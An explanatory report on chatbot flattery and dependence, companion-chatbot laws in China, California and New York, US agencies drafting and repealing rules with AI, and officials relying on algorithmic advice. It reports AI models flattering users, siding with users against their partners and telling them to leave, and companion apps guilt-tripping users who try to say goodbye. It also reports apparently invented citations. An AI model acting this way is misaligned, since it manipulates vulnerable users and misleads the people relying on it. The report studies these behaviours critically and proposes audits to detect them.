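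Over a longer period, flattery slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their real-life social contact. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. Users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

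People seem to act on advice from chatbots. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. These are self-reports, and following advice isn't a mistake if the advice is good.

### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers came from MIT and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

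By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, meaning they felt they needed the chatbot and disliked being without it. But they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat more.

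The randomised comparisons are more reliable, and one of them complicates the case for laws that single out emotional conversation. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person, and some said they had asked friends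 or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the chatbot.

Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, which could have influenced their answers. All of them had also been willing to give it up for $40 a week, so the most dependent users may not have signed up.

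More than 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The effect was larger for people whose accounts were older, but did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. These findings matter for the law because companion rules usually exempt productivity tools, and some treat hours of conversation as a warning sign.

The evidence on companion apps themselves is weaker. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being. However, only 439 of the original 1,182 users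 answered the second survey, and unhappy people may seek more companionship.

### Handing over decisions about one's own life

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who work at Anthropic, and their colleagues used the company's Claude models to classify 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values.

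Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Milder ones were much more common in some areas, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for such harm. In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the users' side, and gave instructions such as "you must leave". Some of these users ended relationships based on its judgments.

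Potential harm is far more common than visible harm. The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in about one conversation in 5,500, for example when someone sent a message Claude had written and then told Claude "it wasn't me". The count probably misses many cases, because a person who regrets a breakup six months later has little reason to tell the chatbot. It could also include false alarms, because a model classified the conversations.

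The accuracy check on those classifications was lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level on all of them except those a human rated "severe".

A chatbot can learn to flatter users without any secret instruction, unlike the chatbots with hidden aims that steered shoppers toward worse products. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, and developers often train models on such ratings. But developers can also train against flattery. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports flattery in 25% of conversations seeking relationship guidance and 9% of all guidance conversations. After Anthropic added training examples based on these conversations,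 Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as its predecessor in a test on relationship guidance, though other changes to the model may have contributed.

### What the three laws require

China's Interim Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction (Article 2, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). They exclude AI for customer service, office work, education and research (Xinhua, 2026). Providers of covered services must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use. Minors and elderly users get extra protection (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

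The December 2025 draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The draft's official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), also barred providers from making it a design goal to replace human company or create dependence. Article 10 of the final measures contains the design requirements (Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*).

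California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations (section 22601). The law excludes bots used solely for purposes such as customer service, productivity or video games (Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*). The main duties, in section 22602, concern suicide, minors and people who might mistake the chatbot for a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator for damages. A bill to amend section 22602 was before an Assembly committee in July 2026 (LegiScan's *CA SB300*).

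Article 47 of New York's General Business Law covers AI companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider must detect | Emotional distress, excessive use | Suicidal statements | Statements about suicide or self-harm |
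| Provider must display | Break prompt after two hours (in the draft) | AI notice if users could be misled; break reminder every three hours for known minors | Notice that the companion is not human, at the start and every three hours |
| Provider must intervene | In crises and excessive use | By referring suicidal users to crisis services | By referring users at risk to crisis services |
| Extra protection | Minors and elderly people | Minors | None |
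| In force since | July 15, 2026 | January 1, 2026; annual reports from July 2027 | November 5, 2025 |

### A nightly question about leaving a partner

Suppose a 38-year-old woman spends 40 minutes every night asking a chatbot whether to leave her partner. She knows it is software and has never mentioned suicide.

In California, the first issue is whether the chatbot counts as a companion. An app sold as a virtual friend clearly does. A general assistant that remembers her might, since she uses it for more than productivity. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it could even cover a hotel's virtual concierge. But the answer makes little difference to her, because she is an adult, nobody has misled her about what she is talking to, and she has said nothing that would trigger a crisis referral.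 The operator must have a suicide protocol, but her nightly question doesn't require it to do anything.

In New York, a companion app must tell users once a day that it is not human. Users who already know this learn nothing from the notice, and it probably would not weaken the chatbot's influence on them either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally.

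The Chinese rules could cover her if the service provides continuing emotional interaction. They would not apply if she used an assistant that counted as a work tool. Where they do apply, distress in her messages would trigger a duty, and so might signs that she cannot decide anything without the chatbot. The draft's two-hour prompt would not help, because she could spend 20 hours a month on the question without ever seeing it.

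Neither American law addresses what the chatbot tells her. It could call her partner a narcissist every night for a month without breaching either law. China's draft came closer, with a ban on services that damage personal relationships and on "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. Such a ban could endanger users with violent partners, because a cautious provider might stop its chatbot from ever advising anyone to leave.

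Testing chatbots for one-sidedness would be safer than banning particular advice. An auditor could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each partner's point of view. If it told both partners that they were right and should leave, it would be siding with whoever was asking. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release, and this test would not involve real users.

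### Whether to target dependence

Supporters of these laws argue that companies profit when users cannot stop. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six companion apps manipulated users who tried to say goodbye, for instance by making them feel guilty. These tactics kept people talking longer. Users also prefer flattery, so a company that removes it may lose them to a competitor. A company that can classify 1.5 million conversations should also be able to look for signs of dependence.

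Detecting dependence across a whole service is much easier than identifying which users are dependent, though. Suppose one user in 1,000 is severely dependent, and a classifier recognises 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 dependent people and 9,990 others. Those errors would matter little if the provider only sent a gentle reminder, but they would matter a lot if it locked people out or called a relative.

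Critics also point out that nobody agrees on what to measure. Fang and colleagues asked people how they felt about being without the chatbot, while Sharma and colleagues looked for statements such as "I can't get through my day without you". Time spent with a chatbot is easy to measure, but in the trial by Zhao and colleagues it did not predict who benefited from a break. Discussing the draft, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, noted that numerical thresholds are hard to define and would probably have to come from later standards.

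Detection also requires surveillance. To notice that the woman has asked the same question for 30 nights, the provider must analyse her conversations about her relationship and link them to her account. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by examining each conversation separately and reporting only group patterns, but a provider must identify individual users to intervene. Better protection could require even more sensitive data. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and want them to consider users' mental condition as well.

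The remaining objection is that adults should be free to choose their own confidants. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, sees this as the main difference between the American and Chinese approaches. American law lets users decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervenes only for extreme risks such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and aims to protect their wider social lives. Some people also have few alternatives. Anthropic found users who had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. In about a quarter of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified as dependent, the user had no working support from other people. Interrupting those users' conversations could take away the only help they have.

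These objections are strong against a duty to diagnose individual adults, but weaker against rules on design. An inspector with a test account can say goodbye to a companion app and see whether it tries to make the user feel guilty. The inspector doesn't need to read private messages or define dependence, and few adults would say they had chosen to be manipulated. The inspector could also run the two-sided quarrel test on general assistants, which matter at least as much as companion apps if most people who seek relationship advice use them.

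Design rules would still miss dependence on a chatbot that is honest, balanced and easy to leave. To find out whether such a chatbot makes people lonelier, a regulator could require large providers to pay for independent trials like the one by Zhao and colleagues, with volunteers who stop using the chatbot for a few weeks. The trials would measure the average effect without labelling anyone as dependent, but the people who rely on the chatbot most would be the least likely to volunteer.

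## US agencies drafting regulations with AI

US officials who write rules about medical software and driver assistance have started to rely on AI themselves. Federal agencies are using or testing it to draft regulations, choose which ones to repeal and sort public comments.

### Where judgement enters a rule

Suppose the US Department of Transportation wants companies to inspect old gas pipelines more often. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), it must generally publish a proposed rule with an explanation, take public comments, and then publish a final rule with detailed reasons. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules before the agency publishes them. Companies and others affected by the final rule can ask a court to strike it down.

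Officials make most of the policy choices before and during drafting. They decide which pipelines to cover, whether to require inspections every year or every three years, and how much cost the extra safety justifies. They also need judgement when they read the comments. If an operator writes that the inspection method does not work on plastic pipes, they must decide whether that is true and whether to change the rule.

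A court then decides whether the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious", rather than whether it is the best one. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, writes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) that an agency can fail this test by ignoring an important part of the problem, relying on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

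### A draft in 20 minutes

The Transportation Department plans to use its version of Google's Gemini to draft regulations, ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

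The demonstration was weak evidence for these figures. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text. A pipeline rule without that text, for example, would explain why inspections matter but not require them. Because the presenter supplied only a topic and some keywords, any policy choices in the document must have come from Gemini.

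The presenter reportedly called most of the explanatory part of a regulation "word salad" and expected staff to catch Gemini's errors. Some employees objected that writing rules requires expertise in the subject, the statutes and the case law, and one said their job would be to proofread. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared Gemini to "a high school intern". The department also had fewer people to check Gemini's work, having lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

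"We want good enough," Zerzan said of the new rules, according to notes of the meeting. This is a reasonable position because people can die while a rule is delayed. Suppose a careful pipeline rule would prevent two deaths a year, and a rough one would prevent 1.6 but take effect two years sooner. Ten years after the rough rule took effect, each would have prevented 16 deaths. After that, the careful rule would pull ahead, and the rough rule would prevent no deaths at all if a court struck it down at the start.

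### Deletion as the default

An earlier plan used AI to choose rules for repeal. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, proposed a "delete list" of half of all federal regulations, or about 100,000 rules. Staff would review an AI tool's suggestions before finalising the list, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. According to DOGE's presentation, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had used the tool for decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write "100% of deregulations".

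FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes SweetREX, a DOGE tool that would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would decide. But DOGE told staff to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case" and to write down their reasons if they disagreed, so keeping a rule the tool proposed eliminating took more work than deleting it.

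DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut the time needed for rulemaking by at least 90%. In its presentation, it estimated that people take about 36 hours to review 100,000 comments and that the tool would take 2.4 hours. That gives people only 1.3 seconds per comment. At a minute each, one person would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year. The tool might therefore save even more time than DOGE claimed, but an estimate that understates the human work this much is no evidence that the tool can do that work well.

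### What agencies have used AI for

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has moved more slowly. Its list of AI uses has 82 entries, many of them routine, such as scheduling and comparing documents. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) calls the agency's practical adoption of AI "much more aspirational than real".

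The table lists uses that bear directly on regulations, including comment-sorting tools described in Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) and a Treasury tool mentioned in Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

| Agency | What the AI does | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department | Drafts proposed rules | Used for an aviation rule, still unpublished in January 2026 |
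| Transportation Department | Sorts comments by topic and sentiment | In its AI use plans |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Classifies comments as for, against or neutral | In use |
| EPA | Summarises comments and drafts replies | Pilot in one region |
| EPA | Ranks scientific studies for reviews of air-quality standards | In use |
| Treasury | Identifies rules to repeal and drafts documents | Listed by Treasury |
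| HUD | Recommends rules to delete | In use in 2025, according to three employees |

The EPA does not classify its comment pilot as "high-impact", because it says the summaries and draft replies are not the "principal basis" for its decisions. The EPA is therefore judging for itself how much it relies on the tool, as employers do under New York's hiring law.

No agency appears to have acknowledged that AI drafted a particular published regulation. HUD's list of AI uses omits SweetREX, and a person familiar with the DOGE documents told FedScoop that neither those documents nor the government's official register showed whether the tool had led to any repeal. Readers also cannot reliably identify AI-written text, as the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling points out in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*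 (2026). Regulations drafted with AI may therefore already be in force without anyone outside the agencies knowing.

### What courts have decided

By late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an agency may let AI draft a regulation. In the closest case, the Department of Health and Human Services had changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy to favour programmes that teach only abstinence. In a ruling reported in August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the changes as "likely arbitrary and capricious". Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that, of seven articles the department had cited, two appeared to be invented and three others were not in the journals named. Cooper called such citations a hallmark of AI.

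The ruling does not depend on whether the department used AI, because the false citations would have been a problem even if a person had invented them. It shows that courts can catch mistakes that anyone can check by looking up a journal. Courts would have much more trouble with a draft that cited real studies for a policy no official had thought about.

Another judge ruled in May 2026 that DOGE had unlawfully cancelled a large number of grants. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT to judge in under 120 characters whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes. But the judge objected to the use of race, gender and other protected characteristics, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). Staff could have broken the law in the same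 way by using a list of keywords instead of ChatGPT.

Ascher thinks a challenger could argue that an agency acts unlawfully if it only proofreads an AI draft, even if the draft contains no errors. The APA requires agencies to consider the relevant factors and respond to comments, and an agency that approves a model's reasoning without examining it has arguably done neither. Ascher calls such arguments reasonable but untested.

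To make this argument, a challenger would have to know that AI wrote the rule. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, meaning they assume officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Dooling argues that this presumption made more sense when people could assume agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. Some challengers have tried to get the evidence through freedom-of-information requests. A lawsuit described by the law firm Mintz (2025) accuses agencies of failing to respond to those requests.

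Even a successful challenge to a rule may soon protect fewer people. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel a rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court decides they may not, a judge who finds a rule arbitrary might protect only the people who sued.

### Cheap drafting could mean more rules

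So far, most of the evidence that AI will increase the number of rulemakings consists of stated intentions. Zerzan spoke of "flooding the zone", and DOGE set a target of deleting 100,000 rules. Repeals would add to the number of rulemakings because they generally have to go through the same process as new rules.

AI saves time in other professions, but not necessarily 90%. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, it cut radiologists' reading workload by less than half. Drafting is also only part of making a rule. If a rule takes 24 months, six of them for drafting, cutting the drafting time by 90% would shorten the whole process to 18.6 months. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that agencies' biggest obstacle is corporate and political opposition, which faster drafting would not remove.

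If agencies produce more drafts without hiring more reviewers, each draft will get less attention. Ascher argues that agencies should generate no more text than their staff can properly review. Nobody has shown whether AI has changed the number of rules or the time officials spend reviewing each one.

### The first draft could change the policy

AI could also change what rules require, because officials start from its draft. The best documentary evidence is HUD's instructions, which made deletion the starting point. If 10% of the 100,000 deletions DOGE wanted were mistakes and staff caught 40% of those, they would miss 6,000, although commenters or courts might catch some later. The 40% is about the share of wrong AI advice that people rejected in one experiment.

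An elected government is entitled to prefer fewer regulations, but its agencies must justify each repeal and, as Ascher notes, may not fully prejudge important questions. HUD's instructions told staff to look for "potential overreach" and burdens beyond what Congress required. Competent lawyers can disagree about what counts as either, so an employee who defers to the tool may be adopting a debatable reading of the law. A sycophantic model could also produce the result that whoever wrote the prompt wants.

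Employees may follow the draft without being told to. If a model proposed pipeline inspections every three years, it might sway an official as the agent swayed analysts in the farm advisory trial, especially if the official had not yet considered annual inspections. But those analysts were new to farming, while some of the Transportation Department's rule writers have decades of experience in their field. Their drafts also go through White House review and public comment. No published study has tested whether AI changes such officials' policy choices.

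Agencies may also know little about how training shaped a model's recommendations. SweetREX runs mainly on Gemini, which HUD did not train. *FAR from the APA*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, explains that agencies usually buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial products, which make it hard to demand information about training. The post recommends negotiating contracts that require this information. That might help with a general audit, but training data would reveal little about why the model recommended deleting a particular housing rule. Running the same rule through the tool several times, with the question worded differently each time, would be easier and probably more informative.

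### Staff may not have worked out the reasons

The reasons for a rule could become weaker if staff no longer work them out themselves. Ascher quotes Dooling's warning that "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". For example, an official explaining why inspections every three years are enough may discover while writing that the evidence supports annual ones. The same official may never notice this if Gemini provides a fluent explanation.

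The only documentary evidence for this is plans and complaints, such as the "word salad" remark and employees' fear of becoming proofreaders. The health department's false citations suggest that nobody checked the sources, but the citations appeared in grant documents rather than regulations, and no one has established how the department wrote those documents. Rule writers might repeat an AI's arguments as their own, as most of the farm analysts did, or become less able to reason unaided after years of editing drafts, but nobody has measured either effect among rule writers.

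A fair comparison should also include how agencies wrote rules before AI. They already hire contractors to read and summarise comments, and they often settle most of a rule before the public sees it, according to Notice & Comment. They write their explanations after the decision, partly to defend against lawsuits. AI could improve those explanations if staff used it to look for weaknesses in their argument. The Transportation Department has lost more than 100 lawyers, which could make its explanations less thorough whether or not it uses Gemini.

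Arbitrariness review is poorly suited to detecting this problem, because courts mostly judge the agency's written explanation and are reluctant to question officials about their thinking. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, and better models will make fewer of the errors that now reveal an agency's carelessness. A rule could then pass review more easily even if officials had thought less about it.

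### Tasks that staff can check

Agencies have backlogs that AI could reduce. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recommended practices for using AI to find outdated or redundant rules, typing errors and wrong cross-references. FedScoop reports that a bill introduced in the House in January 2026 would require an annual AI search for redundant and outdated rules, with agencies deciding what to do about them. A lawyer can confirm a wrong cross-reference in a minute, but deciding that a rule is no longer needed takes much longer. Agencies should therefore not automatically accept a tool's judgment that a rule is unnecessary because the tool is good at finding wrong cross-references.

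Ascher similarly proposes that agencies avoid using AI for any rulemaking task where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a rule against one court decision, but can't easily check it against every relevant precedent. Skerry argues that verifying an AI-generated body of evidence would take longer than having experts assemble it. That may be true for a complicated safety rule, but it is a poor reason to reject using AI to find typos.

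Using AI to sort public comments is harder to judge. The Office of Personnel Management says it received 40,500 comments on a rule that made it easier to dismiss some federal employees. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. Software can sort comments much faster, and agencies may need it if AI also makes comments easier to write. Skerry describes a Southern California air-quality authority that rejected a rule on gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

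But an agency has to answer the significant objections, and counting supporters and opponents will not identify them. Suppose 40 of the 40,500 comments raise a significant objection and the software misses two. If staff checked 400 comments at random, they would have only about a 2% chance of seeing either one. It would be better to run the software on past rulemakings, as Ascher suggests, and compare its summaries with the agency's own analysis. The agency could then learn how often the software misses objections that staff had thought important.

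### Disclosure, prompts and reasons

A 2022 law already requires agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but the lists do not identify which rules each tool helped write. Skerry wants agencies to disclose when and how they use AI in rulemaking and to label any document that AI wrote, even in part. The REAL Act, a bill, would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications. It had been introduced but not passed as of February 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

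A label saying that an agency used AI would, on its own, help people challenging a rule only a little. The same label could appear on a rule where staff used AI to correct grammar and on one where they used it to choose the policy. Soon almost every document might have one. Agencies would also have a reason to disclose as little as possible, since admitting that AI drafted a rule could lead to a lawsuit.

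More detailed records would be more useful. *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes Ascher's request that the Office of Personnel Management disclose which AI product, if any, it had used for the rule on dismissals, along with the prompts, the outputs, and how staff had used and checked them. Ascher bases the request on older court decisions that require agencies to explain the data and computer models behind their rules, but accepts that these decisions may not cover every use of AI.

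An official's prompts can show a bias that isn't visible in the final text. "Explain why annual inspections are unnecessary" and "Compare annual inspections with inspections every three years" could both lead to a polished case for the longer interval, but an official who used the first prompt never asked about the alternative. Ascher wants officials who review a draft to see the prompts used to write it, which would be useful even if the agency never published them. Records of edits are harder to interpret, since an official who changes almost nothing may still have spent a week checking the draft.

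Agencies could also require the responsible official to write the main reasons for a rule personally, before opening an AI draft. Two pages would be enough to explain what problem the rule solves, which alternatives the official rejected, and why. AI could then help with the hundreds of pages that follow. Some officials would have a chatbot write the two pages too, and a superior might not be able to tell from the text. The superior could find out more by asking the official in person about specific choices, such as why inspections are every three years instead of every year.

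## Inspectors, supervisors and reviewers who use AI

Agencies now use AI to help draft rules and, once the rules are in force, to help officials decide which businesses to inspect, which companies to investigate and which products are safe to sell. Studies of some inspectors, police officers and judges found that they often ignored software's advice, sometimes when it was better than their own judgement.

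### Restaurant inspectors with a better list

In early 2016 a large American city tested two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect. Its inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them, so it mattered which ones they picked. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*.

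Each inspector ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. The city added restaurants that two algorithms ranked highly, shuffled the combined list and asked the inspector to work down it. The simple algorithm averaged the violations from each restaurant's past inspections. The complex one was a machine-learning model that also used Yelp reviews. The city scored violations by severity, giving one point for standing water, for example, and five for inadequate refrigeration.

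| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average points when visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The restaurants the algorithms picked had over 70% more violation points than those the inspectors picked, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own. The Yelp data made no detectable difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a large one.

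These figures give a rough estimate of how many points inspectors missed by overriding the list. Inspectors visited 228 of the restaurants in the table and found about 1,830 points. If they had made the same number of visits in the list's shuffled order, they would have found about 10% more. If they had visited all the algorithms' picks and used the remaining 23 visits on their own picks, they would have found about 40% more. Both estimates assume that the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited. That may be wrong, because inspectors could have skipped places they knew to be clean.

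When city staff asked inspectors why they had departed from the list, the most common answer was that it ignored distance. But one of the algorithms' picks was often closer than the restaurant the inspectors drove to next. The inspectors also weren't significantly better at reaching overdue restaurants or finding serious violations. Glaeser and colleagues suspect that the inspectors trusted rules of thumb, for example that older restaurants are dirtier. The restaurants that only inspectors picked averaged 7.3 years old, compared with 3.2 for the simple algorithm's picks and 1.7 for the complex one's. Dislike of algorithms is a less likely reason, because the city told inspectors only that its data team had added some restaurants.

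The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), reports that inspectors overrode the list partly to pursue other goals, but did not do much better on those goals overall. The researchers also interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose. In one department from the earlier round of interviews, 39% of 36 inspectors had never used the software's recommendations. The pilot city eventually stopped using data to choose which restaurants to inspect.

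But giving an algorithm more authority does not always help. In a Peruvian trial with 95 analysts and 1,405 enforcement cases, analysts were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time if an algorithm had chosen it than if a manager had. That is a large drop, since analysts in the comparison group finished only about 40% of cases on time. Suggesting a completion date, which almost any office could do without AI, raised the on-time share by about 4 points.

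### Advice that officials already agree with

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. Participants assessed teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from an expert. In the first two experiments, members of the public followed the algorithm no more than the expert, which the researchers counted as an absence of automation bias. Participants may still have followed bad advice, but they did not give it extra weight for coming from software.

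The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor a tendency to follow stereotypes. Shortly before, a scandal had broken over the Dutch tax authority wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

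Dutch police officers were also selective in an experiment described in *‘Just like I thought’*. They trusted and followed a mock predictive policing system when its recommendations matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Such officers may catch a faulty recommendation, but they may also reject a fair one that contradicts a prejudice.

An agency could easily miss this kind of selective reliance. Suppose an inspector overrides 30% of an algorithm's recommendations, which looks like healthy independence, but accepts nearly every recommendation to visit an immigrant-owned restaurant and overrides most recommendations to visit chains. The result is discriminatory even if the algorithm is fair. To notice, the agency would have to compare override rates for different kinds of restaurant.

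Some officials are much better than others at overriding an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges deciding whether to release defendants on bail. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm. Allowing everyone to override the algorithm therefore wastes its advice, while forbidding all overrides wastes the best judges' knowledge.

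### What UK regulators are testing

Four UK regulators share their experience with AI through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the Information Commissioner's Office; and the communications regulator, Ofcom. DRCF (2026) reported in June that all four have given staff AI productivity tools and that some are testing AI for enforcement.

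The CMA has built an AI agent that goes through online shops as a customer would. It looks for practices such as drip pricing, in which a shop advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees at checkout. The work has helped the CMA open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others.

The FCA ran a short pilot that used language models to look for "sludge", design that puts obstacles in customers' way, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. Staff normally look for it by clicking through websites. In the pilot, the models posed as different kinds of customer and completed many audits quickly. But they misread some pages and needed carefully written prompts to give consistent results, and the FCA concluded that people still had to check their work.

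Staff who check only what the software flags won't find what it misses. Suppose 200 of 10,000 shops hide compulsory fees, and an agent flags 160 of those shops along with 300 honest ones. Staff who check all 460 can clear the honest shops, but they never see the 40 offenders that the agent missed. As with software that sorts public comments, the best test would be to run the agent on material that staff had already checked by hand. DRCF gives no error rates for either tool, so the CMA's eight investigations show that its agent can find suspected offenders, but they don't show how many it misses.

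Several of the regulators are developing tests that compare an AI tool's answers with reference answers. These tests are easy to repeat but take staff a lot of time to prepare, and they work best when the requirements are easy to state. Like other tests of software alone, they do not show whether staff will notice the tool's mistakes.

### Elsa, the FDA's assistant

The FDA exempts some medical software from its device rules if doctors can check the software's advice. Its own reviewers now have to check the advice of Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model that the agency launched in June 2025. Elsa helps staff summarise reports of side effects, review plans for clinical trials and choose sites to inspect.

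*FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, Wagner's note to clients of a law firm, reports the FDA as saying that tasks that took reviewers two to three days now take six minutes with its AI tool, Elsa. Six minutes leaves little time for checking. If a task used to take 20 hours and a reviewer now spends five hours verifying Elsa's answer, the time saved is about 75% instead of over 99%.

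The time saved on a whole review would be smaller still. At a conference in May 2026, FDA officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed (Turow, 2026, *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*). If Elsa did all of that instantly and nothing else changed, the work would still take about half as long as before. The FDA does not appear to have published a comparison of reviews done with and without Elsa.

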